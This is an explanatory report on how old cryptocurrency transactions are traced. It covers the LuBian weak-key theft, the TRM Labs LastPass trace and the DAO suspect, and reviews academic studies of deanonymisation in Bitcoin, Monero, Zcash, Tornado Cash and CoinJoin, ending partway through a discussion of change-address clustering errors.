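The messages, written in the extra-data field of Bitcoin transactions, were sent to the addresses that had received the coins and asked for their return. According to Arkham, the sender spent 1.4 bitcoin on 1,516 transactions, which makes a hoax unlikely. Max He, in *When Randomness Isn't So Random*, is more cautious. He dates the messages to July 2022 and July 2024 and reports that they offered a reward to "the whitehat who is saving our asset" (a well-intentioned hacker). But the private keys of LuBian's old wallets were already compromised, so anyone could have sent messages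 from them. An impostor would also have had a motive to spend 1.4 bitcoin, since a reply might have led to coins worth billions.

Later evidence supports Arkham's account. Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) reports that, in court filings, representatives of LuBian and of the man who allegedly controlled its coins have said a hacker struck in December 2020. They aren't neutral, because he wants the coins back, but their statements are the kind of confirmation that Reitter lacked.

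The published amounts differ, partly because they measure different things. Baker McKenzie supplies the figure from the US government's court claim.

| Source | Bitcoin | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reitter, April 2024 | About 50,700 | Coins that left the weak wallets he knew of on 28 December 2020 |
| Arkham, August 2025 | 127,426 | Coins stolen from LuBian |
| Baker McKenzie, on the claim of October 2025 | About 127,271 | Coins in US custody |
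| He | About 137,000 | Coins that left a larger set of weak wallets within two hours, including about 9,500 that went to LuBian's own payout address |

Subtracting the 9,500 from He's total leaves about 127,500, close to Arkham's figure. The US figure is 155 bitcoin (about 0.1%) lower than Arkham's. Reitter's figure is much further from Arkham's, and Arkham doesn't explain how it found the additional coins. Reitter had probably found only some of LuBian's weak wallets.

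Milk Sad had already underestimated the size of another group of wallets in this way. In 2023 it found 2,630 wallets with weak keys and similar small deposits from October 2018. Two years later, a hint from an anonymous researcher helped Milk Sad realise that the wallets' maker had often generated many keys in a row from one starting value. The original search had tested only the first key from each value. Milk Sad's *Update #13* (2025) raised the count to 227,294. Milk Sad published all the known addresses but still doesn't know who made the wallets or why. Someone has since emptied them. The update's author suspects thieves but calls this unconfirmed, because the owner has never come forward.

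One writer mistakenly implies that LuBian's fortune was in the roughly 220,000 wallets on the published list. Milk Sad describes typical deposits to those wallets of 0.0002 bitcoin or less, and LuBian's coins were in a different group with a related flaw. Readers can check this by looking up the addresses.

### Who took the coins, and how the US got them

On 14 October 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced a forfeiture claim for the coins, then worth about $15 billion, and said they were already in government custody. It also announced charges against Chen Zhi, the founder of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. Prosecutors allege that Chen ran compounds where trafficked workers were forced to defraud people online, and that he laundered the proceeds through LuBian. They say he personally kept the keys to the 25 wallets that contained the coins. Chen denies the charges.

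Only ten weeks earlier, Arkham had described the coins as still in the hacker's possession and ranked the hacker as the thirteenth-largest bitcoin holder on its platform. The coins had moved to new wallets in June and July 2024. If this was the US government taking control of them, the government already held the coins when Arkham attributed them to the "LuBian Hacker" in August 2025. Arkham has since labelled the wallets as belonging to the US, according to MEXC's *AS Mencuri Bitcoin Senilai $15 Miliar dari Raja Penipuan Tiongkok?*. Arkham had followed the coins correctly, but the ledger doesn't show when a private key changes hands, or whether coins that move to a new address have a new owner.

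US officials have not explained how they obtained the coins. A Chinese state cybersecurity agency said in November 2025 that the 2020 hack was probably a state-level operation led by the US. According to MEXC, the agency argued in part that ordinary hackers would not have left the coins untouched for almost four years after the hack. This is weak evidence, because most of the Individual X and Bitfinex coins also lay untouched for years.

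The weak keys would explain how someone took the coins from LuBian in 2020, but not how the US later got them from the taker, unless the taker's new wallets were weak as well. This seems unlikely, because thieves were searching the ledger for such wallets in 2023, but the coins didn't move. So either the US government had the coins from the start, or it later got them or their keys from whoever did. A white-hat hacker might have handed them over, and He suggests that the authorities may have gained control of the person who held the keys, adding that no public evidence shows that the government calculated the keys itself.

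Finding LuBian's original keys on someone's laptop would prove much less than finding Lichtenstein's key file did, because anyone could have computed LuBian's keys. The keys to the wallets that received the coins would be better evidence, but the public doesn't know who held those between 2020 and 2024.

The forfeiture case in federal court in Brooklyn may force the government to explain how it took the coins. The court has allowed people to file claims after the original deadline of 15 December 2025, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Byteing Back* (2026). Dozens of parties want the coins, including victims of terrorism who hold judgments against Iran and say that LuBian mined the coins there with the regime's backing. Chen, whom Cambodia has extradited to China, is also a claimant. On 10 March 2026 his lawyers asked Judge Rachel Kovner to dismiss the case and to make the government disclose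 how it took the coins. Prosecutors replied that he has no standing. When Bloomberg Government reported on the dispute two weeks later, the judge had not decided who would get the coins, and nobody had publicly identified the thief.

### LastPass: an old breach with recent thefts

LastPass is a password manager that stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults, each opened with a single master password. In 2022 hackers copied backups of about 30 million vaults, some of which also held the private keys to customers' cryptocurrency. The hackers could guess master passwords on their own computers indefinitely, and they were still emptying wallets in 2025. When TRM Labs, an analytics company, published its findings in December 2025, the breach was three years old, but many of the transactions it had traced were far more recent.

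TRM Labs' *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach* covers more than $35 million in thefts. The company noticed that the thieves had loaded the stolen bitcoin keys into the same wallet software, which gave the transactions a shared format and fee setting. The thieves converted other cryptocurrencies to bitcoin and deposited the coins in Wasabi Wallet, a program that mixes coins through CoinJoin. About $28 million went through Wasabi in late 2024 and early 2025. Another $7 million came from a wave of thefts that TRM Labs identified in September 2025.

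TRM Labs says it matched deposits to withdrawals by treating the thefts as one campaign and looking for a group of withdrawals whose total value and timing fitted the deposits as a whole. The firm calls the fit "statistically unlikely to be coincidental" but gives no probability.

The strength of such a match depends on how the analysts chose the group of withdrawals. Suppose a mixer makes 30 withdrawals in a week, none larger than 10 coins. There are about a billion ways to choose some of them, but the total must lie between 0 and 300 coins. If the analyst rounds totals to a hundredth of a coin, more than 35,000 groups will share each possible total on average. An analyst who is free to pick the withdrawals can therefore easily find a group that matches the deposits. The match is much stronger evidence if the analyst had already grouped the withdrawals by something else, such as a distinctive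 transaction format. TRM Labs says it looked at such traits but doesn't say whether it did so before comparing the totals.

Much of the withdrawn money went to Russian exchanges that cybercriminals often use, and TRM Labs cites this as further support for its match. But its report also lists "destination addresses with known ties to illicit ecosystems" among the clues it used to undo the mixing. If the analysts selected withdrawals partly because of where the money went, the destinations can't independently confirm the match.

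TRM Labs says that some withdrawals came within days of the thefts, and infers that the thieves did the mixing themselves, though a hired launderer could have worked just as fast. The company also relies on "intelligence" that links wallets on both sides of the mixer to Russia, but doesn't describe it. It concludes that the activity is "consistent with involvement by Russian cybercriminal actors", but it names no individual and can't yet say who broke into LastPass.

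An outsider could test some of these claims with a list of the transactions, but TRM Labs gives no transactions or addresses in its report and keeps its matching technique secret. It also doesn't explain how it established that the victims' keys came from LastPass vaults rather than another leak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Trace $35m in Stolen Crypto to LastPass Breach* repeats the main claims and attributes them to the company, but doesn't check them independently. The public cannot verify the trace, though other companies may hold data that could confirm or contradict it.

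### The DAO: a journalist names a suspect

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the program to withdraw far more ether, Ethereum's currency, than he was entitled to. Most of the network then agreed to reverse the theft by changing the ledger. A minority refused and kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had coins he could sell.

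In February 2022 the journalist Laura Shin named a programmer as the likely attacker in the 2016 theft from The DAO. The attacker had exchanged some of the coins for bitcoin and later put them through Wasabi, a wallet that mixes users' coins. Shin reported that Chainalysis had matched the deposits into Wasabi to withdrawals and traced those to several exchanges. An employee of one exchange confirmed to one of her sources that the customer had bought Grin, a privacy coin, and withdrawn it to a server whose name pointed to the programmer. The programmer told Shin that her conclusion was factually inaccurate.

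The investigation relied on a new method (undoing the mixing) and a new off-chain record (the exchange's information about the withdrawal). Anyone could follow the coins as far as the mixer, but beyond it readers had to trust Chainalysis and an unnamed employee of the exchange. A police investigator would have requested the exchange's records formally, and a defence lawyer could have challenged them. In principle, someone else could have chosen the server's name. Shin had other circumstantial evidence, so her case didn't depend on the name alone, but no court had tested any of it when she published.

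Such a mistake could do a lot of harm. If TRM Labs matched the wrong withdrawals, it has misdescribed where some unnamed people's money went. If the analysis behind Shin's article is wrong, she has publicly accused an innocent man of one of the best-known thefts in cryptocurrency.

### Successes without a count of failures

The firms that publish these traces also sell tracing services. TRM Labs ends its LastPass report with a list of what its customers can do, including undoing CoinJoin transactions "at scale". Arkham invites readers to follow the LuBian coins on its platform. These commercial interests don't make the findings false, and a firm that makes a bad mistake in public may lose customers. But that risk encourages accuracy only if outsiders can discover the mistake, which is hard when the firm withholds the transactions.

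There are legitimate reasons for secrecy. James McGovern, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that disclosing tracing methods could compromise future investigations. Publishing a list of addresses could also alert a thief who hasn't yet cashed out. Both reasons are weaker for coins that have already gone through an exchange. A firm that won't reveal its method could still report how often the method gets known cases right.

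A more basic problem is that firms have much more reason to announce a successful trace than a failed one. Ten published successes could come from ten attempts or from a thousand. Neither Arkham nor TRM Labs says how many other old thefts it has examined without result. Milk Sad, a volunteer group with no tracing service to sell, did report that it could not explain more than 227,000 wallets.

None of these reports contains or cites a count of how many of a given year's known thefts were still unsolved after one, five and ten years. The industry publishes annual totals of the amount stolen, but these don't show how much investigators later traced or recovered. For example, Bloomberg Government quotes a Chainalysis estimate that hackers linked to North Korea stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024. Without figures on how many thefts were later solved, nobody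 can use the published cases to estimate the chance that a thief from 2016 or 2020 will eventually be identified.

A count of how many old thefts have been solved would depend on what "solved" means. The US has the LuBian coins, but the public doesn't know who stole them. Shin named a suspect in the DAO theft but didn't prove his guilt or recover the money. TRM Labs says it has traced the LastPass money to exchanges, but it reports neither a culprit nor a recovery. The count would also miss thefts that nobody has recognised. A list of 2020 thefts made before Arkham's announcement would probably have left out LuBian, which Arkham considers the largest of all.

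## Academic re-analysis of old transactions

Academic researchers publish their methods, and many also release software and data so that others can repeat the work, whereas analytics firms have a business reason to keep their methods secret. But researchers rarely see an exchange's customer files, and they seldom try to name anyone. Their studies therefore test how much can be learned by applying a new method to old ledger entries with little other information.

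### A clock in Bitcoin's first blocks

In *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization*, Blackburn, Huber and colleagues (2022) investigated who mined bitcoin between its launch on 3 January 2009 and 9 February 2011, when its price reached one dollar. Each block paid its miner 50 bitcoin, and a successful miner usually ended up with rewards at many addresses that the ledger did not openly connect.

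The connection came from the extranonce, a number permanently recorded in each block. To find a valid block, a miner keeps changing the extranonce and other throwaway numbers until the block's digest falls below a target. The standard software of 2009 and most of 2010 set the extranonce to zero when the user started the program and raised it by one each time anybody added a block to the ledger. It also rose when the program ran out of values for another throwaway number, but this was rare at first. The extranonce therefore shows roughly how long a miner's program had been running.

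Suppose block 5,040 has an extranonce of 40 and block 5,100 has one of 100. Subtracting the extranonce from the block number gives 5,000 in both cases, so both blocks could have come from a program that someone started at block 5,000. If block 5,060 has an extranonce of 310, the program that mined it had been running since block 4,750, so it was probably on a different machine. On a graph of extranonce against block number, each session appears as a sloping line that ends when the user closes the program.

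Blackburn and colleagues found that extranonce lines alone produced too many wrong links, so they also used what miners later did with their rewards. Many miners gathered their rewards at a single address. The common-input rule already groups the addresses that such a transaction spends from, but not the address that receives the coins. If at least three rewards lay on the same extranonce line, the researchers inferred that a miner was collecting his own coins and added the receiving address to the group. They then looked for groups whose lines overlapped in time, which could mean that they had merged two people, and reviewed the doubtful links by hand.

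The researchers concluded that 64 agents had mined 2,676,800 bitcoin, just over half of the total for the period. They contrast this with an earlier estimate of about 75,000 participants, but the two figures aren't comparable because the 64 are only the largest miners. By the researchers' count, it takes more than a thousand agents to account for 70% of the coins.

To check the groups, Blackburn and colleagues searched forums, chat logs and other public sources for people who had said which addresses were theirs. The grouping put together 2,978 of the 2,982 pairs of addresses with the same stated owner and separated 13,221 of the 13,308 pairs with different owners. The common-input rule on its own missed true links more than 25 times as often as this grouping did.

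These percentages, both above 99%, are weaker evidence than they seem. A user who posts 50 addresses supplies 1,225 pairs, so a few prolific users can dominate the test, as the researchers acknowledge. They also used labels only for agents who had mined more than 150 bitcoin. The test provides little evidence about small miners or people who never discussed their addresses in public.

Blackburn and colleagues associate Nakamoto with the largest group, which has 1,108,550 bitcoin. In 2013, the blogger S. D. Lerner had reconstructed this miner's activity from the extranonce. Apart from Nakamoto, the researchers named only two agents, both of whom had gone to prison for crimes involving bitcoin. One was Ross Ulbricht, the founder of Silk Road.

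The study also claims that police who identified the 64 agents could identify almost anyone, because by December 2017 a chain of six or fewer transactions connected 99.3% of all Bitcoin addresses with one of those agents. But the police would still need an off-chain record at each step to learn who had paid whom, and six records in a row are hard to get when some are ten years old. The chains also prove little about the relationship between the people at either end, since two strangers who use the same big exchange are only a few transactions apart.

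### Eliminating decoys in Monero

Monero is supposed to prevent flow tracing altogether. When someone spends a coin, the wallet lists it with other people's coins as decoys, in a list called a ring. The signature proves that the spender holds the private key to one coin in the ring without revealing which. It also contains a tag unique to the real coin, so the network can reject any attempt to spend that coin again.

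In Monero's early years, users could choose to have no decoys at all. That exposed their own payments, and it also exposed other people's. Take three coins, P, Q and R, which belong to three strangers:

| Transaction | Coins in the ring | Candidates at the time | Coin spent, after elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, January 2015 | P, Q, R | Three | R |
| 2, March 2015 | P, Q | Two | Q |
| 3, November 2015 | P | One | P |

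The elimination works backwards from transaction 3, which has only P in its ring and so must have spent it. Nobody can spend a coin twice, so P was a decoy in transaction 2, and the coin spent there was Q. That leaves R as the coin spent in transaction 1.

In January 2015 the owner of R was hidden among three possible spenders. The owner lost that protection ten months later, when a stranger spent P without decoys. The owner had done nothing since January, unlike the holders in the court cases, who exposed themselves by moving their own coins.

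In *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (2018), Möser, Soska and colleagues applied this elimination to the ledger's first three years. They could identify the real coin in about 62% of the inputs that had at least one decoy. For the rest, they used the age of the coins. People often spend coins soon after receiving them, but the wallet software picked many decoys that were much older. They estimated that an analyst who guessed that the newest coin in each ring was the real one would be right about 80% of the time.

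Kumar, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *A Traceability Analysis of Monero's Blockchain*, independently used both elimination and age, and also found that most inputs were traceable. Elimination is a deduction from the rule that a coin can be spent only once, while a coin's age supports only a guess. Both methods reduce the ring to an ordinary link between two transactions, without identifying the spender.

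Holders could also expose a coin by using it on two ledgers. In 2018 other developers launched rival versions of Monero that copied all existing coins. Someone who spent the same coin on both ledgers produced two rings with different decoys, and the real coin had to be in both. *An Empirical Analysis of Monero Cross-Chain Traceability* (2018) tested this and traced only a small share of inputs. By then Monero's developers had tightened its rules.

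### Monero's decoys since 2017

Those tighter rules, introduced in 2017, blocked the techniques that Möser and colleagues had used. The developers had learned from the solved transactions how old real coins usually are when people spend them, and had designed the choice of decoys to match. With no newly solved transactions after the change, they could not keep the match up to date, the Monero project (2025) explains. Wallets still choose decoys largely based on spending habits from the first three years, when daily transactions were less than a tenth of their 2025 number.

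A researcher known as Rucknium developed a method to estimate the current habits from the rings, although nobody knows which coin in each ring is real. *OSPEAD-docs* (Rucknium, 2025) describes the two steps of this method, called Optimal Static Parametric Estimation of Arbitrary Distributions (OSPEAD). The first separates the standard wallet's rings from those of other wallets, which choose decoys differently. The second uses the standard wallet's public rule for choosing decoys. Subtracting the ages that the rule would produce from the ages found in the rings leaves an estimate of the real coins' ages.

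An analyst can then make a better guess than picking the newest coin. Let *f* be the share of real coins that have a given age when spent, and *g* the share of decoys that have that age. The probability that a particular coin in the ring is the real one is proportional to *f*/*g*. In an invented ring of three, the coins are an hour, a week and a year old:

| Age of coin | Share of real coins (*f*) | Share of decoys (*g*) | *f*/*g* | Probability of being real |
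|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 20% | 5% | 4 | 73% |
| One week | 10% | 10% | 1 | 18% |
| One year | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 9% |

The best guess is the coin with the highest ratio. If decoys had exactly the same ages as real coins, every ratio would be 1 and the analyst could do no better than chance.

Monero's rings now contain 16 coins, so a random guess at the real one would be right 1 time in 16, or about 6%. For standard wallets since August 2022, Rucknium estimates that an analyst using the best guess would have been right 23.5% of the time. With the decoy ages he proposes, the figure would have been 7.6%.

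At 23.5% accuracy, more than three in four guesses are wrong, and the analyst usually cannot tell which ones are right. Errors accumulate along a trail, so if the guesses were independent, an analyst who followed a coin through three spends would get all three right only about 1.3% of the time. Such guesses are far too weak to identify anyone on their own, though they might help an investigator who already has a suspect and other evidence. The 23.5% estimate also depends on the statistical separation working as intended, and OSPEAD had not been through formal peer review when the Monero project described it.

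*Monero Traceability Heuristics* (2024) examines bugs in wallet programs that made some decoys recognisable again. In *Uniformly Most Powerful Tests for Ad Hoc Transactions in Monero*, Goodell, Salazar and Slaughter (2025) propose a test to distinguish ordinary spends from transfers people make to themselves, though they describe it as low-power.

### The plan to abolish decoys

Monero's developers intend to replace rings with full-chain membership proofs. A spender would prove that the coin is among all the coins on the ledger, without listing decoys. Parker (2024), in *Full-Chain Membership Proofs Development*, says this would enlarge the anonymity set from 16 to about 100 million. Without decoys to rule out, analysts could not use elimination or age-based guessing.

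Monero's FCMP++ upgrade is late. The newsletter Monero.how reported a target of mid-2026, but in April 2026 a developer asked for money for a three-part audit. Monero's *FCMP++ Integration Audit* aims only to have the code largely ready for use after the third part. In *jeffro256 full-time development 2026Q2*, another developer, jeffro256 (2026), reports helping to launch a public test network and review the first part of the code. On 20 October 2026, EconoTimes' *Monero's FCMP++ Privacy Plan Would Replace Ring Signatures* reported that the upgrade was still not active and had no activation date.

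Monero hasn't introduced the improved decoy ages either. Its *Roadmap* lists OSPEAD as "upcoming". The project says a network-wide upgrade would be the safest way to introduce it, but that the disruption might outweigh the benefit because full-chain proofs are due next. That reasoning is sensible if the wait is short, but in the meantime every payment from a standard wallet goes onto the ledger with decoys whose ages are known to be wrong.

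### Recognisable habits in Zcash

Zcash has ordinary public addresses, which work much as they do in Bitcoin, and a shielded pool, where cryptographic proofs hide who pays whom and how much. Newly created coins had to pass through the pool before anyone could spend them. The developers concluded that every coin ever created was part of the anonymity set, and that Zcash therefore offered far more privacy than currencies that rely on mixing.

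Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of Anonymity in Zcash*, tested this claim on transactions from the launch in October 2016 to January 2018. They studied coins entering and leaving the pool, where amounts and public addresses are visible, and did not try to break the cryptography. Much of the traffic came from founders and miners, who had to use the pool and did so in regular patterns. The founders, who received a share of new coins, repeatedly withdrew almost exactly 250 coins at a time. Mining pools paid more than a hundred members in a single transaction. Setting aside the activity that the researchers could attribute to founders, miners and a few other recognisable patterns reduced the anonymity set by about 69%.

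A separate study, *On the linkability of Zcash transactions* (2017), looked for round trips, in which an amount entered the pool and the same or nearly the same amount came out. If someone deposits 13.7294 coins and 13.7294 coins leave an hour later, both transactions probably belong to the same person. Using this method, the study matched 31.5% of the coins sent into the pool. A match on a round number such as 10 is much weaker evidence, because many people move 10 coins.

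Few people used the pool as its designers had hoped. *Incentivising Privacy in Cryptocurrencies* (2019) counted more than two million Zcash transactions and found that 83.8% were fully public. In the round-trip study, only 1.9% of shielded operations moved coins solely within the pool. That share matters for judging the attack, because the amounts entering and leaving the pool reveal nothing directly about payments inside it. Both studies found weaknesses in how people used Zcash, but not in its cryptographic proofs.

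### Careless withdrawals from Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs as a set of programs on Ethereum. Each program accepts deposits of a single size, so no one can match a withdrawal to its deposit by amount. A user deposits, say, 1 ether from one address and later withdraws it to another, using a cryptographic proof that shows they made one of the deposits but not which one.

In *Blockchain is Watching You* (2020), Béres, Seres and colleagues studied the mixer's first few months, from December 2019 to 4 April 2020. They linked a withdrawal to a deposit when both used the same address, when both paid a fee rate that nobody else had paid, or when one of the two addresses had sent money directly to the other. In one case, a depositor set a rate of 5.130909091 gwei (billionths of an ether), and a withdrawal with exactly that rate came 140 blocks later.

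| Size of deposit | Withdrawals | Linked to a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ether | 1,272 | 218 (17.1%) |
| 1 ether | 833 | 110 (13.2%) |
| 10 ether | 738 | 60 (8.1%) |
| 100 ether | 132 | 7 (5.3%) |

Perhaps people who moved larger sums were more careful, but seven links are too few to say much about the largest pool. The links also affect careful users, since anyone can rule out a linked deposit as the source of the remaining withdrawals.

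Most of the linked users withdrew within a day of depositing. For the smallest deposits, Béres and colleagues could cut the average number of candidate deposits from 400 to about 12 by considering only those made in the previous day. But if the user waited longer, the right deposit isn't among the 12.

Researchers built profiles of addresses from the time of day they were active, the fees they paid and the other addresses they dealt with. On 129 pairs of addresses that shared a registered name, the best profile cut the number of possible matches to about a third. When the researchers tried the profiles on Tornado Cash, they had no independent list of correct answers, so they checked the results against links they had drawn themselves from fees and transfers. Those links come from careless users, who may be easier to profile than others.

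*The Anonymity Gap* (2026) is a similar study of newer shielded pools for decentralised finance. It measures how far their anonymity sets shrink, using data up to 30 July 2026. Its code and data are public, so outsiders can repeat the analysis.

### CoinJoin after the mix

A CoinJoin hides a coin among others of the same amount, but how the owners later spend their coins can undo some of this. In *Analysis of input-output mappings in coinjoin transactions with arbitrary values*, Gavenda, Svenda and colleagues (2025) examined Bitcoin transactions up to 6 April 2025 from Whirlpool and two generations of Wasabi, the three main coordinated designs. They counted how many mixed coins were later spent together with other mixed coins. When that happens, the common-input rule suggests that the coins have one owner. If ten equal coins leave a CoinJoin and three are later spent in this way, an analyst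 who can identify the owners of those three has seven candidates for each of the others instead of ten, a loss of 30%.

The average loss was 30% to 50% for Whirlpool, roughly 25% to 40% for most of the life of Wasabi's first version, and under 20% for its second version. These are upper estimates because they assume that every joint spend helps the analyst, when it helps only an analyst who knows something about who put coins into the mix.

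The timing of the anonymity losses matters more for late tracing than their size. Most of the loss occurred within a day of the CoinJoin, and almost none came after a year. (The survey *SoK* (2025) places the full 10% to 50% loss in the first day, but Gavenda and colleagues give that range for the total.) An analyst who waits ten years for mixed coins to be spent together will, on average, learn little more than one who waits a year. Zhong's joint spend came eight years after his theft, but his is a single case involving an unusually large hoard, and his mistake involved coins he hadn't mixed.

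Gavenda and colleagues also tried to work out who owned which coins in the second version of Wasabi, where participants can put in and take out different amounts. Each person's outputs must add up to their inputs minus fees, so a program can list every division of the coins that balances. They tested their program on 220 simulated transactions whose true division they knew, and the list always included it. But the list grows exponentially with the number of coins, and they judged a complete list infeasible for a typical real transaction, which has hundreds of inputs and outputs.

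Even with a complete list, the analyst would still have to choose from it. The researchers found a possible way to do that. Wasabi's software splits each user's money into standard amounts by a partly random procedure. When the researchers simulated this procedure, their first attempt reproduced the exact split for 29% of wallets. Some splits are therefore much more likely than others, and a future method might exploit this. For now, the researchers conclude that attributing coins from large Wasabi transactions is still very difficult.

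The difficulty of tracing individual coins in large mixes is a reason to be cautious about TRM Labs' claim to have followed the LastPass thieves' coins through Wasabi. It doesn't contradict the claim, since the company matched a whole series of deposits and also used information from outside the ledger.

### Why upgrades don't help past transactions

Developers can respond to studies like these by changing the software, but this helps only payments made afterwards. Payments already on the ledger keep their weaknesses because nobody can easily rewrite old entries. Blackburn and colleagues write that such leaks "cannot be retroactively patched". Launching a new currency from the old ledger wouldn't help either. Bitcoin Cash, for example, shares Bitcoin's early blocks, including their extranonces.

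Researchers can re-analyze old transactions as often as they like. People who used Monero in 2015 chose their decoys two years before researchers measured how much eliminating decoys could reveal, and they can't add better ones now. OSPEAD's improved decoys, if they arrive, will protect only new rings. Rucknium needed an estimate to design those decoys, and because he published it, anyone can use it to make better guesses about which outputs were really spent in rings made since August 2022.

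An upgrade can still limit how far an analyst can trace old payments. Suppose an analyst correctly guesses which Monero coin someone spent in 2023. If the payee spends the proceeds after Monero adopts full-chain proofs, the proofs will hide the spent coin among about 100 million coins. The 2023 payment remains exposed, but the analyst can't easily follow the money to an exchange that might have recorded a name.

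Tracing old transactions can also weaken the privacy of new ones. In a currency that uses decoys, a wallet may pick a decoy coin that analysts already know was spent elsewhere, which does nothing to hide the coin actually being spent. *Toxic Decoys* (2025) calls such coins toxic and proposes sorting coins into fixed groups, each serving as its own anonymity set. Full-chain proofs would also reduce the problem, since a few million such coins would matter little among 100 million.

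Better software does not guarantee better privacy, because mixing depends on many people taking part. Hawkins, Levett and Shahandashti (2026), in *No Country for Old Privacy*, searched Bitcoin's ledger for mixing and found more than 5 million likely CoinJoins. The kinds of mixing they could detect typically made up less than 1% of transactions, and their use fell sharply after major regulatory actions. When Wasabi's main coordinator closed in 2024, users scattered among smaller ones, and Gavenda and colleagues measured larger losses of privacy that summer. People who mixed coins in July 2024 had less protection on average than those who mixed in 2023, despite having newer software. The losses fell again once one new coordinator had attracted most of the users.

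### When the ledger lacks the answer

All these methods use information that was on the ledger from the start or that a later transaction added. The extranonce was in every early block, and the 250-coin withdrawals were publicly visible. This doesn't mean that every old secret will eventually be revealed.

In the earlier CoinJoin example, Ines and two strangers each put in one coin and each receive one. There are six ways to match the three new coins to the three people, and all six would have produced the same transaction. When different events would have left identical ledgers, no method, even with unlimited computing power, can determine from the ledger alone which of them happened.

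This obstacle differs from the one that stopped Gavenda and colleagues from listing every division of a large Wasabi transaction. They were limited partly by computing power, a problem that faster machines or a better algorithm could reduce. Encryption is a third kind of obstacle, because the ledger may contain the information in a form that nobody can read at present but that a quantum computer might one day decrypt. An anonymity set of 100 million doesn't by itself show which kind of obstacle protects the spender.

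Information missing from the ledger may exist elsewhere, depending on how the mixer works. In JoinMarket, another CoinJoin system, one participant pays the others to take part and assembles the transaction, so that participant knows who owns every coin in it. Investigators who seized that person's computer might find all of this information. In the second version of Wasabi, nobody knows who owns every coin, but each user's wallet contains part of that information.

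The same limit can also affect people who aren't tracing transactions. In 2026 researchers discovered a flaw in Orchard, one of Zcash's shielded pools, that could have let someone create coins from nothing. An emergency upgrade on 2 June fixed it. The Merkle's *Zcash Proposes Ironwood, A New Shielded Pool to Restore Supply Verification* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but users can't verify this because the pool's privacy would also hide payments made with counterfeit coins.

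The ledger shows the total number of coins that have entered and left each pool. Zcash's developers therefore proposed closing Orchard to new deposits, having users move their coins into a new pool, and preventing more coins from leaving Orchard than had entered it. If holders try to withdraw more than that, the excess will be a sign of counterfeiting, revealed by what they did after the flaw was fixed.

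## Tests of tracing methods against known answers

Even when the ledger contains enough information to connect two addresses, an analyst can connect the wrong ones. To measure how often this happens, researchers need ground truth, meaning cases whose correct answer they know independently of the method being tested. Such cases are scarce for old transactions, because people rarely disclose which output was their change. Researchers have found ways to compensate, but each one limits how far the measured error rates apply to a real investigation.

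### Change addresses that later spending revealed

Möser and Narayanan built their ground truth from cases where a later transaction spent the change together with coins from an earlier input address, the kind of slip that would have confirmed Ines's change address. They looked for these cases among transactions with exactly two outputs, which made up 75.8% of all Bitcoin transactions up to June 2021. They assumed that one output was a payment and the other was change.

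The researchers found 53.41 million candidate transactions and discarded about a third. The largest group they removed, 15.17 million, had change addresses that anyone could already have identified at the time. The gambling site SatoshiDice, for example, made 5.77 million transactions with only 50 change addresses. The researchers also removed transactions in which both outputs seemed to return to the sender, and those from a huge cluster around the failed exchange Mt. Gox, because that cluster probably already included unrelated users' addresses. That left 35.26 million transactions from 3.6 million clusters.

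These answers are only as reliable as the common-input rule used to derive them. The researchers filtered out likely CoinJoins but acknowledge that some errors may remain. The set also over-represents people who reuse addresses and spend from several at once. Three or more inputs appear in 38.9% of its transactions, compared with 7.6% of the two-output transactions whose change was still unknown. The error rates therefore describe people who left this kind of evidence. The set under-represents careful holders, who are more likely to remain unidentified after ten years.

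### What the error rates measure

A change rule's true positive rate is the share of change outputs it correctly identifies, and its false positive rate is the share of payment outputs it wrongly labels as change. Most of the 26 rules that Möser and Narayanan tested produced few false positives, but each typically found only 10% to 30% of the change outputs.

Combining the rules worked better. When the researchers counted each rule as a vote and required a large majority, they found about 39% of the change at a false positive rate of 0.06%. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. It found 82% of the change at the same false positive rate.

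They also tried the classifier on two sets of transactions from other sources. One contained 11,196 ransom payments that other researchers had attributed to the ransomware Locky and Cerber. The other contained 268,774 transactions between labelled services such as exchanges and gambling sites. They scored the classifier by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen change output above a randomly chosen payment. This probability was 99.86% in the original test, 99.6% for the ransom payments and 97.6% for the services.

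The last figure means that the classifier put the pair in the wrong order 2.4% of the time instead of 0.14%, or about 17 times as often. Some of the labels used for the check may be wrong, but exchanges and gambling sites may also build transactions in ways that ordinary wallets don't. An investigator following stolen coins is likely to meet such services, so the error rate from the original test may be too low for the transactions that matter most.

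The accuracy of these rules also changes over time. Analysts can often recognise a payment by its round amount, but this has become less useful, probably because round amounts have become rarer. Comparing transaction formats has become more useful as Bitcoin has acquired more optional features. After many wallets began to adopt a new format called SegWit in late 2017, rules based on matching formats produced more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because a user who updates a wallet can look like a different person.

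### How a few wrong links merge unrelated clusters

Möser and Narayanan applied their method to about 310 million transactions whose change output was unknown. They accepted an output as change only if the classifier gave it at least a 99% probability of being change. In testing, this threshold had a false positive rate of 0.044%. They accepted 155.56 million outputs. If the tested rate held, somewhat more than 130,000 of these, fewer than one in a thousand, were payments to other people.

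But clustering magnifies such errors. If two exchanges each control a million addresses and an analyst mistakes one payment between them for change, the analyst will merge the two groups and wrongly attribute a trillion pairs of addresses to a common owner. The same mistake between two people with one address each would affect a single pair. Large services have many customers in common, so an analyst will eventually misread one of the payments between them.

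When Möser and Narayanan accepted every predicted link, one cluster grew to 223.9 million addresses. It contained 113 of the 273 services that they could recognise from published labels. They call this cluster collapse, because the groups no longer separate one owner from another.

They prevented most of it by also using the classifier's confident predictions of payments. If one cluster appears to have paid another, the two probably have different owners, so the program refuses to merge them even when some other transaction suggests a link. This blocked 413,608 merges. The giant cluster disappeared, though seven cases remained in which two labelled services had merged. The result depended heavily on how certain the researchers required each link to be:

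| False positive rate for change | Cases of labelled services merging, with the safeguard |
|---|---|
| 0.044% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 12 |
| 1% | 60 |

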